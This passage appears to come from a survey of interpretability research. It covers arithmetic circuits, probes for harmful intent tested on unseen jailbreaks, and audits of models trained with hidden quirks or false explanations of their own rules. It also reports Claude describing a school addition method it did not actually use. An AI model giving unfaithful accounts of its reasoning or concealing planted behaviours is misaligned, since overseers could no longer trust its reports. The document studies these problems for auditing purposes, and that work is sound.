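cos(*wa* + φ) + cos(*wb* + φ)

where φ varies from neuron to neuron. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that such neurons always form a disc. If the two waves have unrelated values of φ, they form a torus (the surface of a ring) instead, as they did in a network that received its two inputs separately. Neither case gives the clock's circle, and the researchers conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". These neurons fit the pizza formula well. According to a calculation that Wu and colleagues reproduce from earlier work, averaging ReLU neurons of this form over all values of φ gives the pizza formula, up to a constant.

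The word "clock" covers two claims. Zhong and colleagues took it to mean that attention has already added the angles before the MLP begins, and that claim is in serious doubt. Nanda and colleagues had claimed only that attention and the MLP together compute the sum, which is compatible with a disc at the MLP's input. Nanda and colleagues' findings about the circles, the frequencies and the form of the output scores also still stand. But the later results concern the MLP's input, and don't by themselves explain why the output scores of Zhong and colleagues' two networks depended so differently on the distance between *a* and *b*.

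The proof by He and colleagues gives a fuller description for groups like this one, where the order of the elements doesn't matter. Each neuron settles on one frequency, usually the one that happened to be strongest at the start of training, and the errors of many neurons cancel out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents trigonometric identities as the algorithm that researchers recovered and doesn't mention the later dispute.

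### Addition in language models

Language models learn to add as a by-product of predicting text, so their training doesn't particularly favour a tidy method. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) concludes that they combine many simple rules of thumb. The paper sorts individual neurons by the pattern each responds to, such as results within a certain range. One late-layer neuron, for example, responded to results between 4 and 6, and the tokens it promoted most were "5", "005" and "05".

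*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes a more orderly method, in which models place numbers on a helix and add them with a version of the clock algorithm. The helix combines a straight line for size with circles that repeat at intervals such as 10 and 100. This account applied an algorithm proposed for small networks to language models in the same year that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that small networks don't use it. Their result weakens the argument by analogy from small networks, but it doesn't refute the helix account, because they did not study language models. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) offers a third account, in which separate groups of neurons compute the units, tens and hundreds.

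Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one that estimates the size of the answer and one that works out its last digit. In the second path, which resembles a memorised table, one feature is active when the inputs end in 6 and 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. If the first path narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, for example, the only candidate that ends in 5 is 95.

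When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to learn to do the arithmetic without such help. Someone who relied on the model's explanation would wrongly attribute the school method to it, and correct answers would never reveal the mistake. Some wrong answers wouldn't reveal it either, since an answer of 85 could come from a forgotten carry or from an estimate that was slightly too low.

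In all four accounts, the model computes partial results in parallel and combines them near the end. None describes a model that works from right to left and carries digits. In several, the model also separates a number's rough size from its last digits. A circle that repeats every 10 represents the last digit, and the line through the helix represents the size, so the trigonometric account and Anthropic's trace may partly describe the same activity in different terms.

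The accounts differ on how unified the process is. A circle treats all ten last digits the same way, while a table or a collection of rules could handle each case separately and miss some. None of the accounts has yet displaced the others, and more than one could be right because the studies covered different models.

### How typical these cases are

Group multiplication and modular addition are well known partly because researchers disagreed about them, so they can't show how often attributed algorithms are wrong. Confirming an explanation usually attracts less attention than overturning it, which makes errors look more common than they are. But many explanations of language models have probably never been checked by a second team, so any errors in them would go unnoticed.

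The corrections also show that researchers can find the field's mistakes. The coset paper appeared ten months after the matrix paper, and the unified account followed ten months after that. Researchers published their code or trained networks, so others could examine these directly rather than relying on summaries. The clock interpretation took longer to correct, with nearly three years between the original paper and the finding that a supposed clock network contained a disc.

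Conditions were unusually favourable, however. Stander and colleagues say they were helped by a small network, access to every possible input, and a thoroughly studied mathematical task, but they still found it very hard to be confident in their conclusions. Researchers who study how a language model writes or reasons have none of these advantages and could take longer to notice a similar mistake.

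In another respect, these tasks may exaggerate the problem. Groups have an unusually rich theory, with theorems that connect matrices to cosets, so mathematicians can describe the same weights in several precise ways. Most language tasks have no comparable theory, so there may be fewer rival explanations, or the rivals may only be too vague for anyone to show that they conflict.

These cases give limited support to the claim that people prefer familiar algorithms. Zhong and colleagues call the pizza algorithm less intuitive than the clock, and researchers did find the clock first. But the revised explanations also use mathematics that people understand, so the cases don't show that networks compute in ways people cannot describe. The best candidates are the networks that nobody has explained, including about half of those that Wu and colleagues trained and the many without clean circles that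 Zhong and colleagues set aside.

For the two mathematical tasks, as for XOR, the rival accounts predict the same answer to almost every question. They differ mainly in what they predict when someone changes the network internally, for example by isolating one circle. But language models make mistakes in addition, and nobody can test them on every sum, so an account based on rules with gaps could predict errors on different sums from an account based on a circle that treats all digits alike.

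## Testing explanations on unseen inputs and planted rules

If two explanations agree on every input researchers have tried, the most direct way to choose between them is to test the model on an input where they disagree. This avoids some of the problems with patching, because the model processes the new input normally. The test is also hard to pass by accident, since nobody could have fitted the explanation to answers that didn't exist yet. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, give the example of Darwin, who in 1862 examined an orchid with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimetres long. He predicted that Madagascar had a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar, and the moth was discovered more than four decades later. Biderman and colleagues think AI researchers rarely make such predictions.

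A prediction about new inputs can fail for reasons other than a bad explanation. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests in English, and researchers explain this by saying that it detects harmful intent. Their probe for harmful intent is active on every refused request. They then try the same requests in Zulu.

- The model may comply, which means its own behaviour has changed.
- The model may refuse, but only because it refuses anything it can't read well. The explanation then no longer describes the model.
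- The model may detect harmful intent and refuse as before, while the probe stays inactive because Zulu text produces different activations. The readout has failed, although the explanation is still right.

A researcher who sees only an inactive probe can't tell these cases apart, so each needs its own test.

### Simplified models on new inputs

In a study first released in 2023, Friedman and colleagues tested whether an explanation of a model still describes it on new inputs. They trained two-layer transformers, small even for the time, on strings with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. They then scored how well the networks predicted closing brackets that came at least ten positions after their matching opening brackets.

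Friedman and colleagues then simplified the second layer's attention in three ways. An attention head compares a vector for the current position (the query) with a vector for each available position (the key), and draws most on the positions whose keys match best. Researchers often study these vectors by keeping only the few directions along which they vary most, which is a projection in the strict sense. Friedman and colleagues first ran the network with the projected vectors to see whether it still behaved the same way. In a second version, they grouped the vectors into clusters and replaced each vector with its cluster's centre. In a third, they kept the original vectors but made the head attend only to the best-matching position.

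| Test strings | Accuracy of the original | Projected or clustered vectors | Attention to one position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar bracket structures | Perfect | Nearly always the same predictions | Close match |
| New structures | Nearly perfect | Poorer match, with more mistakes | Close match |
| Deeper nesting | About 75% | Poorer match, with more mistakes | Slightly more accurate than the original |

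On familiar structures, four directions were enough to reproduce nearly all of the network's predictions. Someone who tested only those structures would have concluded that the other directions didn't matter, and so would have underestimated how well the network handles new structures. Studying the version with attention to one position would instead have led them to overestimate how well the network handles deep nesting.

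The original networks seemed to compute the nesting depth at each position and then search for the most recent unmatched bracket at the current depth. The simplified vectors captured coarser information, such as whether the depth was odd or even. That may be enough for easy strings, but a simplified version with eight directions failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original succeeded.

A similar gap appeared in larger networks that predicted the next character of computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained them on Java functions and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified networks matched the originals better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gap was largest for predictions that depend on a precise rule, such as closing a bracket or repeating a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one head, which seemed to copy repeated text, reduced agreement with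 the original network on repeated names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. But Java functions with deeper nesting than in training showed no visible gap, perhaps because real code offers other clues to which bracket comes next.

One possible cause is that Friedman and colleagues chose the directions and clusters using only training strings. Including some deeper strings might have helped, but less so if the network represents an important feature only weakly, because methods that keep the largest variation would still discard it. Friedman and colleagues compare the problem to early research on the retina, which used simple bars and grids as stimuli. Some retinal neurons respond only to an object that moves differently from its background, so experiments with bars and grids could not have revealed their function.

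### Predicting which rule a network will follow

Li and colleagues examined their 270 bracket networks on ordinary strings only, then tried to predict from what they found how each network would treat strings on which the nesting rule and the equal-numbers rule disagree.

The networks had one to three layers and differed in their training settings and random seeds. On 1,000 strings that the equal-numbers rule accepts and the nesting rule rejects, 66 networks accepted every string and 28 rejected at least 90%. Another 18 based their answers on the first bracket, and the other 158 were in between.

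The 18 networks can't have used the first-bracket rule on ordinary strings, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the strings they should reject. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a circuit left over from early training, which the networks suppress on familiar strings but not on new ones. An explanation could therefore correctly describe how these networks handle ordinary strings and still make wrong predictions about the disputed ones.

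Li and colleagues based their predictions on which brackets each attention head attended to just before the network gave its answer. In the string `())(((`, the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones only at the third position, so that position violates the nesting rule. They called a head hierarchical if its attention separated violations from other positions on at least 80% of the ordinary strings that contained both. They expected networks with such a head to follow the nesting rule.

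Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the disputed strings. Looking for such a head missed about a third of the networks that rejected most of these strings, perhaps because a network can also check nesting with nearly uniform attention.

They also compared the method with simpler ways of predicting the rule. The table shows the probability that each predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so guessing scores 0.5.

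| Predictor | Training settings seen before | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If other networks with the same settings are available, there is no need to look inside, because the number of layers and the other settings predict the rule better than the internal evidence does. Looking inside helps when the settings are new, which is closer to the position of a developer with a new model. General statistics, such as the largest attention weight, predicted the rule as well as the hierarchical heads did without using the idea of nesting, so the human concept added little to the accuracy of the predictions.

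Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 79 language models that turn statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that moves the main verb's auxiliary produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while one that moves the first auxiliary starts with "Doesn't". The training sentences fitted both rules. Of the 59 models with a head that attended to the main auxiliary, 76% mostly followed the main-auxiliary rule on new sentences. The published figures imply that about 67% of all 79 models did too, so this result is much weaker than the one for brackets.

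### A pattern that works against the rule it predicts

A natural reading of the bracket result is that hierarchical heads check the nesting. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing every head to attend equally to all positions, which removes any hierarchical attention pattern.

There were two main kinds of hierarchical head. One kind always attended more to violations. The other attended to violations if the string ended on one, and otherwise to the remaining positions. Both kinds predicted about equally well that a network would follow the nesting rule. Removing attention patterns made networks with the first kind follow the rule less closely, as expected, but it made networks with the second kind follow it more closely, so the second kind's attention pattern had been reducing the behaviour it predicted.

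This reversal appeared when Li and colleagues sorted heads by their attention on the disputed strings. When they instead used attention on ordinary strings, as they had for the predictions, removing either kind of head tended to weaken the nesting rule. A quarter of the heads of the second kind changed their behaviour between ordinary and disputed strings, which may account for some of the difference. In the question-forming models, removing the predictive heads had almost no effect. Li and colleagues call the reversal a "proof of existence" and not a general result.

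The experiment still shows that predicting a model's behaviour is different from identifying its cause. Li and colleagues defend prediction as a goal in its own right, comparing it to genetics, where correlational studies can link red hair to painkiller tolerance. On this view, a correct prediction about new inputs supports a claim about which rule a network follows, but is weak evidence about which part of the network applies it.

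Ablation tests can also miss important heads. Flattening the attention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, and the effects on ordinary and disputed strings were weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who tested only ordinary strings would probably have dismissed heads that matter a great deal on the disputed ones.

It is unclear how far this approach extends to large models. Li and colleagues could check whether a pattern predicts a rule across hundreds of networks, and they knew in advance which rules were likely. Developers of a large language model usually have one network and no list of likely rules. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still calls detecting generalisation failures a significant challenge for interpretability.

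### SAE probes under shift

Researchers who study large models more often test whether a readout keeps working on new kinds of input. Some early results were encouraging. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) reported that SAE features trained only on text also responded to images of the same concepts, and that a feature for security vulnerabilities responded to both discussions of them and vulnerable code. Anthropic described these observations as very preliminary.

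Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a more systematic test in 2025. They trained detectors to find harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, including prompts with jailbreaks (text designed to get round a model's refusals). They used about 4,000 prompts for training and 3,850 from other datasets for testing, with jailbreaks that the detectors had not seen. They also disguised harmless tasks as harmful ones, for instance by asking the model to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

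They expected SAEs to do well on the new prompts. An ordinary linear probe can use any direction in the activation, including directions that reflect accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe limited to a few SAE latents should be less able to use these differences, provided those latents correspond to the concepts that matter.

Instead, the ordinary probe was almost perfect on both familiar and new prompts, scoring above 0.999 on the new ones, where 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one. No single latent could fit even the training prompts. Probes that used around 20 latents did nearly as well as the ordinary probe on familiar prompts, but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

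Some of the loss came from information that the SAE discards. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the activation, its score fell by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts. On the new prompts it fell by 0.048, about 27 times as much, so testing only on familiar prompts would have made the loss look negligible.

The SAEs did help to expose a flaw in an early version of the data. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a latent for question marks separated the two classes very well. The team removed this and similar clues, which probably helped the ordinary probe as well, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. But Kantamneni and Engels (2025) got similar results with simpler methods when they looked for such flaws. They also tested SAE probes with scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and shifted inputs. Their summary, *Takeaways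 From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, concludes that SAE probes don't consistently beat the alternatives in these conditions.

### What the failure means

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAEs may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some. The dictionary may also represent accidental clues just as well as real ones, in which case limiting a probe to a few latents would not stop it from relying on the accidental ones. Smith and colleagues became less confident that even an ideal SAE should win this comparison.

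The interpretability researcher Sam Marks went further in an online discussion of the results, arguing that the experiment mainly tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. That could be false even if SAEs decomposed activations perfectly. He thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the latents, for example to exclude those that respond to irrelevant clues. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so if a simple probe succeeds at it where SAEs fail, that counts against SAEs. He added that his doubts about SAEs came from many results, not only this one.

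The most important objection for explaining models came from another participant, who suggested that the SAE may have found a concept the model uses that overlaps heavily with what people mean by harmful intent but isn't identical to it. A probe based on that concept would match human judgements less well but might better predict what the model will do. Under this hypothesis, the ordinary probe wins because researchers trained it on the human concept. The experiment can't rule this out, because it scored the probes against human labels. The participant suggested using the probes to predict whether the model would refuse, which would be a better test of an explanation.

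In any case, the ordinary probe's success isn't a success for explanation, since a probe can decode information that the model doesn't use.

### Adapting a dictionary to new inputs

One could adjust a dictionary that fits new inputs badly. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that activations tend to concentrate in a limited number of directions, which change with the kind of input.

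Suppose a dictionary covers only the direction (1, 0), and ordinary activations all lie along it. If new inputs produce the activation (0.8, 0.6), the best the dictionary can do is (0.8, 0), which loses 36% of the activation's squared length. Lim and colleagues measure the mismatch by

Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dictionary‖_F

where Π_new is the matrix that projects onto the main directions of the new activations and Π_dictionary is the one that projects onto the main directions of the dictionary. Here Δ is about 0.85, and Δ² is 0.72, or twice the share lost. They prove that in general the avoidable loss from projecting onto the dictionary's main directions lies between two fixed multiples of Δ².

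The method first rotates the dictionary's main directions onto those of the new activations, then adjusts each latent's direction to improve the reconstruction. It does not change the encoder, so the same latents are active with the same values as before. It needs only about 2,000 unlabelled activations and took under three seconds on the two smaller models, while retraining used up to 100 million tokens.

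They tested it on more recent web text, financial filings, and prompts designed to make models state falsehoods. On those prompts, adapting the GPT-2 transcoder reduced the damage to next-token prediction from 0.047 to 0.001. The score for how much the output depended on the transcoder's highest-ranked latents rose from 0.74 to 0.96. On Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model, the improvements were very small, and the same score rose from 0.789 to 0.794.

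But the geometric account of the problem is incomplete. In the GPT-2 experiment, rotation alone reduced Δ to zero but lowered the score from 0.74 to 0.44. Refitting alone raised the score to 0.85 but left most of the mismatch. Combining the two steps worked best.

Someone who adapts a dictionary would also have to check its labels again, because a latent can respond to exactly the same inputs as before while its estimated effect changes sign. In one example, the model was about to produce the word "American". The three most important latents originally pushed the output slightly away from nationality words as a group, but after the adaptation they pushed towards them, even though their activity hadn't changed. The new effects may be closer to what the model does, but Lim and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the activity fixed doesn't guarantee that a latent keeps its meaning.

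### Planting a rule

Nobody knows the true rule behind most of a language model's behaviours, so nobody can check an explanation against it. To avoid this problem, researchers can train a model to follow a rule they have chosen and then ask someone else to find it.

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) did this with 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B. Each copy received ten named fields, such as price or risk level, and answered yes or no to questions about buying a car, choosing a film or breaking a safety policy. The true rule was a random decision tree that used one to four of the fields.

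They also controlled what the models said about themselves. A third of the models learned to explain their real rule, a third learned to give no explanation, and the rest learned to cite a false rule based on entirely different fields. This matters because a method may seem to read a model's internals when it has only prompted the model to describe its own rule.

An AI agent received ten of a model's answers, sometimes with the output of one interpretability method, and had to work out the rule. Another AI model then applied the proposed rule to 90 further cases. The table shows the percentage of answers it predicted correctly, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

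| Information beyond the ten answers | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE latents with labels | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing with transcoders | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Gradients and relevance patching were the only internal methods that helped consistently. Gradients measure how strongly small changes to each field would affect the answer, and relevance patching refines the same idea. SAEs and circuit tracing gave the agent no reliable advantage over seeing only the ten answers.

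Even the best method had limited success. A program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten answers scored between 76% and 79% without using the model's internals, although limiting the search to trees gave it an advantage, since the rule was a tree. With four relevant fields, every method scored about 57% to 61%, while always giving the more common answer would score up to 60%.

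Relevance patching worked much better for identifying the relevant fields than for predicting answers. When the models gave no explanation, it raised the agent's score for naming these fields from 62% to 78%. The agent often knew which fields mattered but not the exact thresholds.

Zhong and colleagues also examined why the other methods failed. Each method gives every field a score on every case, so they could measure what the scores depended on. Whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for an additional 56% of the variance in the relevance-patching scores, but at most about 2% in the SAE scores. Scores from the logit lens, which converts intermediate activations directly into predicted words, depended mostly on which field was being scored. The logit lens largely detected that the input mentioned a price, whether or not the price affected the decision. Because the rule was known,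 these results measure the difference between features of the activations and features of the model.

The comparison may underrate dictionary methods. The SAEs and transcoders came from a public collection made for the original Gemma model, so they may have had no latents for a rule that later training added. Retrained dictionaries might have done better.

### How the rule got there

Zhong and colleagues argue that their planted rules are easier to find than natural ones, so methods that fail on them are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. This inference depends on the planted rules being easier for those methods to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that the difficulty of finding planted rules depends heavily on how researchers plant them.

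Researchers trained 61 versions of two small language models, each with one of three quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, including example conversations, documents that mention the quirk, and pairs of better and worse answers. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, since a more obvious quirk would be easier to find by any method.

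Some versions of each quirk were still much easier to read than others, and the ranking of the training methods varied with the quirk, the base model and the interpretability tool. Changing the source of the training data also mattered, even when the quirk and the training method stayed the same. Changing the order of the data made little difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation for these differences. However, the test of data order covered only the cake quirk, which was hard to detect in the first place.

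The most realistic method built the quirk into a normal stage of the model's training by changing part of the original data, instead of adding the quirk afterwards. Models made this way were usually among the hardest to interpret. Activation oracles identified the quirk in 10.8% of attempts on these models, compared with 41.1% across all the trained models.

Szablewski and colleagues also made 96 models by training fresh models on the answers of ones that already had a quirk. Activation oracles succeeded on these only 16.3% of the time, possibly because the usual training data have an unnatural style that leaves traces interpretability tools can detect. A model trained on another model's ordinary answers wouldn't pick up that style. If so, some good results on planted quirks, including those from readouts that describe activations in words, may come from detecting traces of the training rather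 than the quirk itself.

Most of the stronger results also required comparing the model with a version without the quirk. An auditor looking for a naturally learned behaviour in a new model often has no such version.

These tests don't establish how closely planted rules resemble natural ones. Even the realistic method changed only one stage of training, in models with about a billion parameters and with harmless quirks. Szablewski and colleagues expect that quirks learned earlier in training would be even harder to detect, but they didn't test this. The bracket and question-forming networks are more natural in one respect, because nobody chose which rule each network would learn, although their designers chose the data so that two simple rules would fit it.

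Researchers can only plant rules they can describe, so tests with planted rules can't show how well a method works on a rule that has no short description. A planted rule also specifies only the model's behaviour. Zhong and colleagues don't claim that their models store decision trees. A model might learn to follow a tree by a quite different internal procedure, and an agent that attributed the tree to the model would still get a perfect score.

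## How far models compute with human concepts

Tests with planted rules don't show how often a network's own variables match human concepts, and the size of the risk depends on this. If networks mostly compute with variables that people already have words for, a labelled readout will usually be roughly right. Otherwise it will often be wrong, though it will still consist of familiar words because those are the only ones available.

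A model's concept may be one that people already have, one they could learn, or one they could never grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if the model depends on it but nobody can translate it into human terms, even with effort. The strong version of their principle of explanatory optimism is that people could understand everything important about a model's behaviour, given enough time, memory aids and good explanations. The weak version is that people could understand most of what is important. Both versions apply only to systems within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. They present the principle as a conjecture and do not argue for it.

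Even the strong version would rule out only important alien concepts, not concepts that people could learn but haven't.

### When concepts translate

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect models to use human concepts. A sled and its surroundings contain billions of variables, but someone can keep the sled's speed steady by controlling about a dozen of them. Wentworth generalises from such cases in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. He conjectures that for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything relevant to distant events, that everyday human concepts are such summaries, and that many kinds of mind learn roughly the same ones.

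If this is right, a network that learns to predict the world should arrive at concepts much like ours, and we should be able to learn any that are unfamiliar. They might be like snow, which people recognise as a distinct thing the first time they see it.

In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) formalised parts of the theory and criticised its progress. They objected that several of its key claims lacked theoretical support, and Wentworth largely agreed.

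Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, later proved a narrower result about when one agent's concepts translate into another's. Suppose Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. (Wentworth and Lorell call these latents, but they have nothing to do with SAE dictionaries.) Each hidden variable Λ must account for everything the observations have in common:

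mediation: *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) × *P*(*X*₂ | Λ)

Suppose Alice's variable also meets a second condition, that either observation alone is enough to determine it:

redundancy: Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

Then Alice's variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable Bob uses.

For example, two photographs of the same bicycle, taken on different days, each show its colour and that day's weather. The weather on the two days is unrelated. Alice's variable is the colour, which meets both conditions. Bob's variable is the colour together with the first day's weather, which is allowed because it also accounts for everything the photographs share. Bob's variable determines Alice's, but the colour alone doesn't determine the first day's weather.

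The converse of the theorem also holds, so only redundant variables come with the guarantee. Bob could use the whole first photograph as his hidden variable, or the whole second one. Alice's variable is a function of Bob's in both cases only if each photograph alone determines it.

This is a theorem, but its conditions may not hold in practice. Wentworth and Lorell note that variables meeting both conditions don't always exist, even approximately. The proof also doesn't show that any particular network contains them. And "a function of" covers functions of any complexity, so a translation could exist that no researcher could find. Sutter and colleagues' near-perfect scores on random networks show how easily a sufficiently flexible mapping can perform computation that the network lacks.

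Language models have a more direct reason to share human concepts. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues that they learn from text in which people have already compressed the world into abstractions, so they imitate the human model of the world rather than the world itself. This argument seems plausible for concepts that people write about, but it is weaker for skills that text doesn't explain, such as mental arithmetic. It doesn't apply to systems that learn without human examples.

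### Whether networks converge

If the world leads different learners towards the same concepts, separately trained networks should develop similar activations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) proposed that networks' activations become more similar as the networks become more capable, even when one learns from images and another from text.

The main test used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, researchers find the *k* = 10 other images whose activations in a vision model are most similar. They do the same with the captions in a language model, and count how many of the ten items appear on both lists:

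score = average of (number of shared neighbours) / *k*

Stronger language models tended to agree more with vision models, but the agreement was modest. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for one pair, which means the two models shared between one and two neighbours out of ten. Unrelated models would score about 0.01.

Other evidence for convergence came from measures that compare the whole arrangement of activations, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA). In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger models can score higher on these measures without being more alike. Longer activation vectors produce higher similarity scores by chance. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, so a high score is more likely to occur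 by chance.

They corrected for both effects by shuffling which caption belonged to which image and recalculating the best score each time. They then set a threshold τ that shuffled data rarely exceed:

calibrated score = (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if the observed score is below τ

If τ is 0.3, an observed score of 0.4 becomes about 0.14. Across 204 pairs of models, this correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks increasingly agree about which items are close to each other, but not about how close they are.

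However, comparing ten neighbours out of 1,024 is a coarse test. If a collection contains only a few cars, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car. In a collection of millions, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption that mentions the same make for a language model. When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection to 15 million items, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on large collections, so the size of the collection alone doesn't explain the fall.

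Agreement between vision and language models stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten. The models therefore share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. More detailed captions increased agreement, but the improvement stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words, which suggests that missing information explains only part of the disagreement.

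*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. The study compared each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that joins all the items. More capable models had more links in common, even after calibration. This trend weakened when the links also had to match in length, and it flattened as this requirement became stricter. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) adds that the training procedure and objective determine which similarity tests independently trained models pass reliably.

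Researchers have measured some convergence between networks, but this is weak evidence that networks compute with human concepts, because the tests don't compare networks with people. The networks also learned from photographs and text that people produced, which alone could explain the convergence. That explanation would matter a great deal for predicting what systems trained on other data will learn, but not to someone studying today's language models, who needs to know only whether the concepts match.

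Similar activations also don't establish what they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) calls this the disjunction problem, after a long-standing puzzle in the philosophy of mind. If a state occurs with horses and also with cows seen in poor light, correlation alone can't settle whether it represents "horse" or "horse or badly lit cow". The paper recommends studying how a system uses its representations in tasks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly count an activation as representing a property only if it contains information about the property, the model uses that information, and an intervention could make the model wrongly treat an input as having the property.

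Even a correct account of what two networks represent would not tell us which algorithms they use. Both could represent numbers as points on the same circle and still add them by different steps.

### What a catalogue of features would miss

Much work on SAEs assumes what a critique from within the field calls the strong feature hypothesis. The hypothesis is that networks represent all of their variables as directions in activation space, and that a person can understand each direction on its own. If so, a long enough list of labelled directions would describe the whole network. There is good evidence for the weaker claim that networks represent many of their variables as directions. Few researchers would defend the strong hypothesis outright, but any plan to make a model safe by listing its features and checking each one depends on it.

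One objection is that a computation may need variables that don't correspond to anything in its input or output. For example, a program that repeats a step five times has to count the repetitions. If a network had a direction for this count, the texts that activated it might have nothing obvious in common, so the usual methods, such as automated labelling, would probably miss it. But the counter is still a human concept, because anyone who knew the program would understand it.

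Another objection is that a system can act on something without representing it anywhere. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. If it chooses a move because of what the search found 200 moves ahead, there may be no activation that contains the reason. A bacterium behaves as if it were trying to reproduce, although it probably has no internal representation of that goal. Someone who searched a similar AI system for a "goal" feature might find none and wrongly conclude that the system pursued no goal.

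Even according to the critique, a literal search of this kind inside a language model would be surprising. The critique is a stronger objection to cataloguing every feature than to looking for particular ones, because finding one worrying feature can be useful even if nobody can list the rest.

Image classifiers provide a clearer example of concepts that people lack. Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, altered photographs so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make a trained classifier mistake, say, a dog for a cat. They labelled the altered dog "cat" and trained a new network on many such pictures, which would look mislabelled to a person. The new network still classified ordinary photographs far better than chance. The changes must therefore have included patterns that help to distinguish cats from dogs but that people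 can't see.

Later researchers found these patterns much less useful to networks trained without labels, so their usefulness may depend on the training task. The experiment also can't show how much language models rely on similar patterns. But it shows that a network can be accurate for reasons nobody would guess from looking at its inputs. A researcher who saw the new network recognise cats would naturally, and perhaps wrongly, assume it was detecting ears and whiskers.

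In a 2025 AI Frontiers article, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that a short explanation of an advanced AI model will leave out unusual cases, which is where the risks often are. Their argument doesn't depend on models using strange concepts. A driver who chooses one parking space over the next often can't say why, because many small influences contributed to the choice. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect AI models to be similar. An advanced model's parameters take up terabytes, roughly a billion times more than a paragraph of explanation, which takes up about a kilobyte. If the paragraph were complete, they argue, developers could presumably have built a much smaller model.

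Size alone doesn't make something unintelligible. An encyclopedia can't be compressed into a paragraph, but anyone can read one of its entries, and much of a language model's size may similarly go towards storing separate facts. The argument is more convincing for single judgements that don't seem to follow a simple rule, such as whether an image contains a pedestrian. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote Geoffrey Hinton's remark that if simple rules could determine this, the problem would have been solved long ago.

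They recommend studying patterns across many neurons, just as meteorologists study weather systems without following every molecule. They report that such methods have made models more honest and removed dangerous knowledge from them. But researchers using these methods usually start with a concept of their own, such as honesty, and could control the model without learning whether it computes with that concept.

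### Learning a machine's concepts

If a model uses concepts that people lack, people could try to learn them. Hewitt and colleagues tested a way to coin words for such concepts. They added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the vectors that represent them. One word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. People already understand length and variety, so these experiments show that the technique can create usable words, but not that people can learn unfamiliar concepts from them.

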